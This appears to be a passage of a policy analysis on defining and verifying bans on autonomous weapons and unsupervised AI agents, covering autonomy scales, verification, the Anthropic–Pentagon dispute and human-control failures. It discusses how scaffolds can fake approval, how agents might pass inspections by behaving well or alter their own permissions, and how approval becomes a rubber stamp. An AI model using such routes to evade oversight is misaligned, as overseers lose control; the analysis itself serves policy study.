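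The classification in the last row is also unstable. Suppose a software update lets the drone attack any similar vehicle nearby if it loses the first one. It could then choose a target within a category, so both the American and the GGE definitions would cover it. Sari notes that homing missiles likewise come closer to being autonomous weapons as their users widen the search. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli weapon that recognises types of target it learned before the strike, already lets its user set whether it attacks secondary targets.

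Suppose instead that the drone has both modes and its operator selects the narrow one. The GGE's main sentence would cover the drone because of what it is capable of, but the exclusion would exempt it because of what people do in a particular attack. A rule on how armies use weapons can apply to one attack and not the next. A ban on possession must either cover the drone or not, because the army possesses it whichever mode the operator selects.

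### The Mitchell scale as a legal test

Mitchell and colleagues are far more specific about software than the diplomats are about weapons. They give a fragment of example code for each of their five levels of autonomy and indicate who is in control. In the fragments, "llm" stands for the language model.

| Level | Example code | What people control | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything the program does | Nothing in the program's course |
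| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | How each function works | When it runs |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | What functions there are | How the program uses them |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | What functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | Nothing | Everything |

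The last line of code describes an ordinary coding agent well. When a programmer asks the agent to fix a fault in a website, it reads the files, writes a change, runs it, looks at the error message and tries again. Even an assistant that writes ten lines of code to draw a chart from a spreadsheet has created new code and executed it. By this test, a ban on fully autonomous agents would cover most coding agents in everyday use in 2026.

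The paper's written definition is narrower because it includes the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". That phrase could exempt the chart-drawing assistant, but it might exempt everything else too. Sandboxes, spending limits and lists of forbidden commands are all predefined constraints. A company could add any of these and argue that its agent was no longer fully autonomous. Legislators could reply that the constraint must be strong, but then they would need to define how strong, and the ban would become a standard for safeguards.

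Developers could also get around the line technically, by writing a single function that runs any command the model gives it. The agent would still count as a multi-step agent, because it only uses a function that its developers wrote, even though it could do whatever a program can do. A court would probably recognize this as evasion, but it would need a principle for deciding when a function is too general. A function that sends an email is clearly narrow, but one that fills in any form on any website is harder to classify, since an agent could use it to open a bank account or set up another agent.

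The top level also doesn't depend on supervision, so an agent belongs there even if it waits for permission before running each program. Anyone writing a law would have to choose whether it covers agents that can write code or agents that act without human control, because these aren't always the same agents.

Mitchell and colleagues describe autonomy as a sliding scale, call levels "one way of categorizing" and acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on the details. The scale suits their purpose of showing how people give up control step by step. But anyone writing a ban has to pick a point on the scale and defend it against a company's lawyers.

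### Three agents under three definitions

Suppose an online bookshop uses three agents. The first writes code to repair the shop's website, but it shows every command to an employee and waits for approval before running it.

The second does the same work with standing approval. The employee has allowed it in advance to change anything in a test copy of the site and to correct any customer record where the error is worth less than €50. It asks only before going beyond those limits.

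The third is scheduled to run at two o'clock every morning, when it looks at the day's sales and orders more stock from publishers. It can use only functions that its developers wrote. Nobody approves the orders, though the manager can read a log and switch the agent off.

The table compares three definitions. The first is the top level of the Mitchell scale. The second is the highest level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where the user can only watch and press an off-switch. The third, from *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, covers only AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

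| Agent | Creates and runs new code | User can only observe | Develops its own objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before each step | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Has standing approval | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Runs on a schedule | Outside | Inside | Outside |

Each of the three agents meets either the first definition or the second, but not both. None meets the third, because all three pursue goals that the bookshop gave them. The third definition works like China's for weapons, since a company could support a ban on "fully autonomous AI" without changing its products.

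A fourth possibility comes from the weapons talks, where the GGE's chair distinguished between people who determine a specific target and people who set a category within which the weapon chooses. The same distinction applies to approval. An employee who approves the correction of one particular record has made the decision herself. If she approves all corrections below €50, she has set a category, and the agent decides which records to change. By this test, the first agent is not autonomous, the second is autonomous when it corrects records, and the third is autonomous when it orders books.

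This sorts the three agents by who decides, which is closer to most people's concern than whether the agent can write code. It also shows that standing approval is a weaker form of human control than it sounds.

A law would still have to list the decisions that matter. For weapons there are two or three, depending on the draft. A bookshop's list might include paying money, changing customer records and publishing text under the company's name, while a hospital would need a different list. A sensible law would ignore nearly all of the hundreds of decisions the repair agent makes about code in its test copy of the site.

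### Vague terms and core cases

Supporters of a ban can reply that law often manages without exact definitions. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a list of every careless act. Sari points out that even "weapon system" has no definition in the law of war, yet military manuals and scholars largely agree on what it means. Ireland argued in the United Nations debate that it was futile to seek agreement on a watertight characterization before negotiations had started. The campaign wants governments to keep a broad working definition and leave the exact one to treaty negotiations.

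This is a good reply where someone has the authority to settle hard cases. A court can hear evidence about a company's agent, and a regulator can publish guidance and revise it every year. A weapons treaty has nothing comparable by default, so each government would classify its own weapons, and the British view of Phalanx shows what that can lead to. Vagueness is therefore less of a problem for a domestic law on agents than for a weapons treaty. The exception is a law that sends people to prison, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, because anyone facing that risk should be able to tell beforehand whether their agent is legal.

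A vague term also needs some cases that everyone agrees it covers. "Autonomous weapon" now has a few, because the American and GGE definitions both cover Phalanx and the Harpy. "Fully autonomous agent" doesn't have any yet, at least among the three agents at the bookshop. A judge interpreting the term would find that researchers agree such agents are dangerous but disagree about which agents qualify.

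Legislators could avoid this problem by starting with a core case, as the two-tier approach does for weapons. The Red Cross's version would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, so governments could stop arguing about whether Phalanx selects targets or merely detects them. Some hard cases would remain, such as a weapon that attacks radar stations with soldiers inside.

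A ban on agents could likewise start with those that can change or bypass their own approval step or off-switch. Such a rule would not cover any of the bookshop's three agents, provided they couldn't change their own permissions. This ability is also easier to test for than full autonomy, because an inspector can try to switch the agent off and examine which permissions it can change. A very capable agent might behave well during the inspection, so the test would be less reliable for the systems that most worry Bengio and colleagues.

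If a ban starts narrow, people may treat everything outside it as approved. New Zealand raised this concern about the exclusion for specific targets, arguing that the exclusion shouldn't free any weapon from other relevant safeguards.

Updates make the problem worse, because they can move a product across the line overnight. An update could make the bookshop's scheduled agent illegal by giving it a tool for changing its own permissions, and the manager might install that update without reading the notes. Under the GGE's December 2025 draft, governments should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A law on agents would need a similar rule.

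## Can the forbidden use be told apart from permitted uses of the same technology?

Even if governments agreed on which weapons count as autonomous, an inspector would still have to work out whether a particular drone is one. A regulator would have the same difficulty with an AI agent. People usually blame "dual use", meaning that one technology serves both the use they want to restrict and uses they want to keep. The term covers three separate problems.

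Civilian and military products share parts. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe how Ukraine's armed forces run small AI models on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards. Civilian robots use the same boards, so a government could hardly keep the boards out of weapons without hurting robot makers.

A single machine can also run with or without a human choosing its targets. A drone's operator might approve every target in the morning and leave the choice to the software in the afternoon. Inspecting the drone afterward may not reveal which mode the operator used, because the camera, motors and program are the same in both.

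Export controls can slow the trade in parts, but they don't affect drones an army already owns. A rule on how soldiers use a drone avoids having to ban it, but someone must be able to find out afterwards which mode they chose.

### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

In 2023 the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use alone can't explain why arms control fails, because every weapon limited by a modern agreement has some civilian use. They think two features of a technology matter.

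Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions differ in appearance, production and deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to spread further.

A government that joins an agreement wants to catch others cheating and to protect its own secrets. If forbidden uses of a technology are hard to distinguish from permitted ones, catching cheats takes more intrusive inspections. If the technology is also deeply integrated, those inspections reveal far more than whether a country is cheating. Foreign inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't arming drones might also learn trade secrets about its power systems, or how many military drones the country could build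 in a war.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970 | Possible with limited inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a missile freeze, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect them, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence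 could tell them apart, and the two countries limited their missiles without inspections.

By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But states accept inspections of these plants, because they reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

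The paper rates 23 of its 29 cases as strong support for its theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. That is a little generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement limits them, but it is hard to think of a government that wanted such an agreement. The moderate case, biological weapons, is more useful. They have been in the dead zone since 1953, yet governments banned them in 1972. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union went on making the weapons in secret. So governments can agree to a ban in the dead zone, but they should not expect to be able to verify compliance.

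### Where autonomous weapons and agents fit

Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to fail because the technology is moving into what they call the "dead zone." Their theory is about distinguishing military from civilian uses, and they don't rate autonomous weapons separately. The weapons campaign has to distinguish one military use from another, so applying the theory to autonomous weapons is an inference.

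By that reasoning, autonomy does badly on both features. As Sauer pointed out, an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remote-controlled one, and a software update may be enough to convert one into the other. No army would willingly let an enemy read the code, because inspectors could learn which vehicles it recognises and therefore how to disguise a tank from it. Sometimes, though, the hardware shows that a weapon is autonomous. A munition that searches for targets for hours and has no radio receiver can't be waiting for anyone's approval.

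Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build agents. He considers them highly integrated, and their military and civilian uses usually hard to distinguish. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model could help with battlefield triage, and a customer support model could analyse intelligence.

AI agents would therefore be in the dead zone too, if the inspector came from a rival state. A domestic regulator is in a much better position because it can have legal power to demand records and isn't a military threat to the company. Companies would still worry about trade secrets, but a law can punish officials who leak them. The more sensitive secrets may belong to customers, since an agent's records can include their emails, medical appointments and bank details. Much of the difficulty with civilian agents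 is therefore detecting forbidden use without violating customers' privacy.

### Proposals for checking weapons

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to use logs without giving away military secrets. An army would record the data and the human command behind each attack. It would keep the record and deposit only a hash, a short code computed from the record, with a treaty organisation. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would hand over that one record, and investigators would recompute its hash. If the result differed from the deposited hash, it would mean that someone had altered the record.

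This is a clever answer to the disclosure problem, because the army reveals nothing until there is a suspicious attack, and then only the record of that attack. But a hash can't prove that the record was true when it was made. An army could log a button press that never happened, or leave an attack out of the log and deny responsibility for it.

Inspectors could also examine a weapon after an incident. They might recover a memory chip from a crashed drone, but a munition that hits its target usually destroys the evidence, and the government that launched it can refuse to help. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone. They concede that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That is a serious drawback for a weapon that might kill hundreds of people in its first malfunction.

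Design limits restrict a weapon before it is used. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended limits on the targets autonomous weapons may attack, and on how long, where and at what scale they may operate. Some of these limits could be built into the hardware. For example, a drone with a 20-minute battery can't search a province all night, whatever its software does. Hickey similarly proposes constraints on particular weapon platforms and draws on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Range was a practical limit for that treaty because it depends largely on a missile's engine and fuel, but inspectors couldn't tell whether a human approves the target by measuring a weapon's parts.

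*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Megan Lamberth, also considers limits on physical characteristics and observable behaviour. It says the main weakness of inspecting software is that an army can update the software as soon as the inspectors leave. The GGE draft's reviews of modified weapons wouldn't solve this, because a government's review of its own update is unlikely to reassure its enemies.

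### A few lines of software

With an AI agent, the equivalent of the drone's two modes is in the scaffold. A language model receives text and produces text. In a chat program, the user reads the answer and decides what to do. An agent's scaffold treats part of the model's answer as an instruction, carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

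```
history = [goal]
while True:
    action = model(history)
    if action == "finished":
        break
    if not human_approves(action):
        break
    history += [action, run(action)]
```

Without the two lines about human approval, the agent runs by itself until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. The model file is the same with or without them, so an inspector who examined only the model would learn whether it is good at using tools, but not whether anyone supervises it.

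The company that runs the model doesn't see those two lines either if the scaffold is on the customer's computer. It sees a series of requests, from which it can sometimes guess. If the model proposes a 400-line change to a program and the next request contains the result half a second later, nobody read the change. A customer could hide this by adding a delay of several minutes, but would then lose some of the advantage of leaving the agent unattended. The guess should therefore work better against careless users than against determined ones.

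A developer could also train a model to refuse to act without a person's approval. But the model's only evidence of that approval would be the text it receives, and a scaffold can insert the word "approved" as easily as a person can type it.

### What outsiders can still observe

Any useful agent interacts with services on other people's computers, and the owners can keep records. The table lists what the owners are likely to see, inferred from how these services ordinarily work.

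| Evidence | Who has it | What it can reveal | If the user has downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | The company running the model | The task, the tools and the pace | Only the user has it |
| Rented computing power | The cloud provider | Who pays, and how much they use | Remains if the user rents computers |
| Accounts | Email services, shops and other websites | Logins and unusually fast activity | Remains |
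| Payments | Banks and card companies | The amount, the payer and the recipient | Remains |
| Agent identifiers | The websites an agent visits | Which agent it is and who answers for it | Remains if the user attaches one |

An agent identifier is a digital credential that an agent presents to a website. The registry of trusted agents in Senator Warner's draft bill could support the use of these identifiers. But a criminal won't attach one, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser may look like a person. Websites could still limit what unidentified visitors can do, though this would also restrict people who prefer to stay anonymous.

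A bank can check whether a human is involved in a payment by asking the account holder to confirm it on her phone. This creates evidence at the time of the payment, whereas a weapons inspector has to look for it afterwards, and the bank has no reason to forge it. Logs are therefore much more useful for civilian agents than for weapons, because companies that don't control the agent can hold many of them. But the confirmation can't show that a human approved the payment if the account holder has given the agent access to her phone.

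Governments have paid most attention to computing power. Hickey considers it the most promising of a model's three main inputs to observe, ahead of data and algorithms. A 2023 order by President Biden singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Gupta and Reddie object that such thresholds miss many weapons. They describe the Ukrainian models as roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, and the boards that run them as about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. They would instead judge systems by their capabilities, using regularly updated tests.

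Their objection is weaker for agents, since planning a long and varied task usually takes a much larger model than recognising a tank. A threshold could help a government find the few companies that train the most capable models, but not the customers who run those models as autonomous agents, because a supervised agent and an unsupervised one can use the same model.

The table's last column shows why downloadable models are harder to police. If a company runs a closed model on its own computers, it can read suspicious requests and close accounts. Once it publishes a model for download, it can't do either, and it can't recall the copies. Banks and websites would still have their evidence, so downloadable models would weaken a ban on unsupervised payments much less than a ban on unsupervised agents. An agent that only searches files on its owner's computer might leave no outside evidence,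 though it is also less likely to harm strangers.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A company can also forbid a use of its model in a contract. In 2026 this led to a dispute over Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model at the centre of the debates about both weapons and AI agents. Claude can answer questions or, given tools, act as an agent. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025.

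The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

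On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

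The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed less about the weapons than about who should set the limit. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that today's technology cannot safely support some uses. The next day, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

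The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the procurement law Hegseth had used. Anthropic had challenged a separate exclusion, under a 2018 law on supply chain security, in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The panel's vote was 2 to 1. Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the full court reverses the panel, the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain.

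Anthropic considered Claude's unpredictability a reason to keep the model away from autonomous killing. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the same unpredictability could justify excluding the company as a supplier, saying "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### What a contract could and couldn't do

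Anthropic had no way of checking whether the department kept to the terms, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "a purely contractual limit". It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring program gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything. Although Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could see no more of this use than if the department had downloaded it. Who runs the computers matters more for verification than whether the public can download the model.

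Anthropic can detect some harmful activity on the commercial version as it happens and sometimes intervene. But in 2025 the commercial version also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A filter for dangerous biology will sometimes block the people who fight epidemics, so technical enforcement has the same difficulty telling uses apart.

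The department also objected to what look like two attempts at verification or control. An Anthropic executive had asked one of its software vendors about Claude's role in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. An under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to a prohibited use. A supplier that can neither observe a use nor ask about it has to rely on its customer's word, though a commander would understandably not want to phone a software company during a battle.

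The customer could also go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A law could bind every supplier, but a contract binds only one supplier and one buyer, so it can't keep a technology out of weapons if competitors will sell something similar without the restriction. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If that is right, other suppliers have a strong reason not to ask for such restrictions.

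The demand for "all lawful uses" leaves the limit to the law, and American law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons in general. Directive 3000.09 lets the department develop and use them after review. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the law, which made them valuable to opponents of autonomous weapons. But Hegseth had a point about who should decide, because voters can't remove a company's executives, and a company can relax its terms whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with most of the restrictions in this contract. People who want a lasting limit have good reason to prefer a statute, even if they fully agree with Anthropic's terms.

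Usage terms should work better for civilian agents, at least where the supplier runs the model and can close an account. Ordinary customers also can't order other companies to stop dealing with a supplier whose terms they dislike. But they can switch to a supplier with looser terms, or download a model and run it where no supplier can monitor its use.

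## Does a human control requirement hold up in practice?

Contracts, treaties and statutes on autonomous systems often require a human to stay in control. Diplomats have argued since 2013 about how to word the requirement. Missile crews, intelligence officers and programmers have shown how easily a person can approve a machine's decisions without controlling them.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

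The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a British campaign group called Article 36. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for a legal duty to keep individual attacks under such control, so approving a weapon before a war would not be enough. In a briefing for British MPs, Article 36 (2015) explained that control is not "meaningful" if a person just presses a button when a computer prompts them to.

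As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, people dropped the last three words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The ambiguity helped any government that wanted to count general decisions made long before an attack as control.

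Governments also replaced the word "meaningful". The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. Article 36 was relaxed about such variations and, in a passage quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, listed "appropriate" and "necessary" human judgement among terms for the same or similar concepts.

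The term "context-appropriate" is a generous concession, because it lets whoever assesses the context decide how much control is enough. It suits governments that own missile defences, since the appropriate amount of human control over a gun may be very small when a missile is ten seconds away. The concession is still sensible, because a ship would be defenceless if a human had to decide on every shot.

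In a larger concession, by December 2025 the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had dropped its November 2024 draft's ban on weapons that operate without human control. The new draft said instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. This made control a means of complying with other rules, which suited governments that consider existing law sufficient.

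The December draft did make the phrase more specific, recommending limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, along with a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair also moved the phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

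In the GGE's last week, in September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because, according to the United Nations transcript, it worried that the old order suggested continuous human supervision, whereas people could also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and mission planning. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army may need. Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgment, readers might conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway was also sceptical, and said the old wording was already a major concession.

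States also disagreed about when people must have control. The chair's proposal would have let people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the attack will be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that a commander who made that determination in good faith could fulfil the duty even if he had little power to restrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore replied that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that under Ireland's wording, a person who must make a judgment has to be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment, but doesn't need constant control.

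The Red Cross took a position between the two sides, arguing that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An officer might therefore meet this requirement by confining a drone to a small area for ten minutes, even if nobody watches it fly. This standard is workable, provided the officer can predict what the drone will do there.

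The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". The chair, In den Bosch, told a later meeting that the report requires both in order to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye had already stated its understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard. At the later meeting, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

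The report also lost several supporting provisions after late changes by the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deleted references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, also lists a deleted requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

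These deletions probably matter more than the order of the words. Stop Killer Robots argues that people can't adequately understand a system's effects unless it is predictable and reliable, and the Red Cross's version of control depends on that understanding. By the chair's account, the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects, but it no longer includes the details that would help anyone check this.

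### Air defence crews

Air defence is the best place to see what operators do in practice, because armed forces have used autonomy there for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems from public sources and examined several accidents. They found that automation had gradually turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who had less routine work but had to judge within seconds in a crisis whether the machine was right.

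Bode and Watts concluded that operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's output instead of simply trusting it. Crews often lacked some of this. Bode and Watts also worried that whenever an army accepted such a limited role for its operators, it made that role seem more normal and so lowered the standard that governments would later call appropriate.

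Studying accidents can show how human control fails but not how often, because accidents lead to inquiries, while an operator who correctly overrules a machine may leave no public record. The accidents are still informative because the people involved were trained, present and formally in charge.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and the equipment that would have connected them to other units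 was still in transit. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving them more control. The report also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many chances for a mistake, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

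Suppose enemies fire nine missiles during a war, and the system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about four false alarms, so almost a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that knows these numbers has reason to doubt an alarm. An operator who considers only the system's accuracy on each flight would trust it far too much.

Newer weapons may make it harder to know who has the relevant information. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find, check and attack a target can change with the circumstances. The person in charge of the launcher may therefore know little about the sensor that found the target.

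### Twenty seconds per target

An air defence crew has little time to decide because the enemy's missile is already on its way. People reviewing targets that software suggests from intelligence files usually have more time, but they don't always use it.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza in *+972 Magazine*, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender, which rated how likely people were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. His check mainly confirmed that the target was a man.

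According to the investigation, a sample check found that Lavender was right in about 90% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking whether a target was a man would miss most of these errors because it couldn't distinguish a militant from a male civilian, and spending 20 minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would hardly help.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law. Six anonymous officers can't show how every unit worked. But both accounts could be accurate, because the military described the procedure and the officers complained that it had become a formality.

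The pace of a campaign alone is weaker evidence. NV, again citing the Washington Post, reports that US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but many officers may have worked in parallel, and the figure doesn't show how long each spent on a target.

Lavender, as the officers described it, would not be an autonomous weapon, because a human approved each target. A treaty that applied only to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover it. Its use would also have met a rule that merely required human approval.

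### Who defers to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could use suggestions described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system.

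People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. How people used the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the human or AI adviser was described as highly competent.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public, not trained soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The researchers also measured people's knowledge of AI instead of assigning it at random, so something else about the knowledgeable participants might explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of short training courses, because moving people from no knowledge of AI to a little could make them trust the machine more without helping them notice its mistakes.

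### How programmers supervise agents

Programmers who use coding agents make this kind of decision many times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that customers had built on its models. Most of the interactions were from late 2025 and early 2026.

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users can instead have all actions approved automatically, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed. In the table, a turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

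| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise an agent, but approve fewer steps in advance and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it's also the change from controller to supervisor that worried Bode and Watts. The interruptions also don't show how many serious mistakes users caught. In nearly a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

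The comparison may also be weaker evidence about the effect of experience than it seems. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure can't settle whether people approve without reading, because careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. A careful user might refuse 70 requests, including 18 of the harmful ones. A careless user might also refuse 70, but at random, which would stop only one or two of the harmful ones.

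The programmer Simon Willison thinks confirmation fatigue is real, and doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps makes them behave safely. He prefers Claude Code's "auto mode" to constant requests for approval. In auto mode, software decides which actions may go ahead, but he notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

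Anthropic's data on customers' agents are broader but less detailed. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in complex ones. Users seem to supervise agents less when the work is hardest to follow, although complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous. Writing a compiler, for example, is difficult but usually harmless.

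An agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. An agent that asks when it is unsure would be useful, but this would not prevent mistakes when the agent is confident and wrong.

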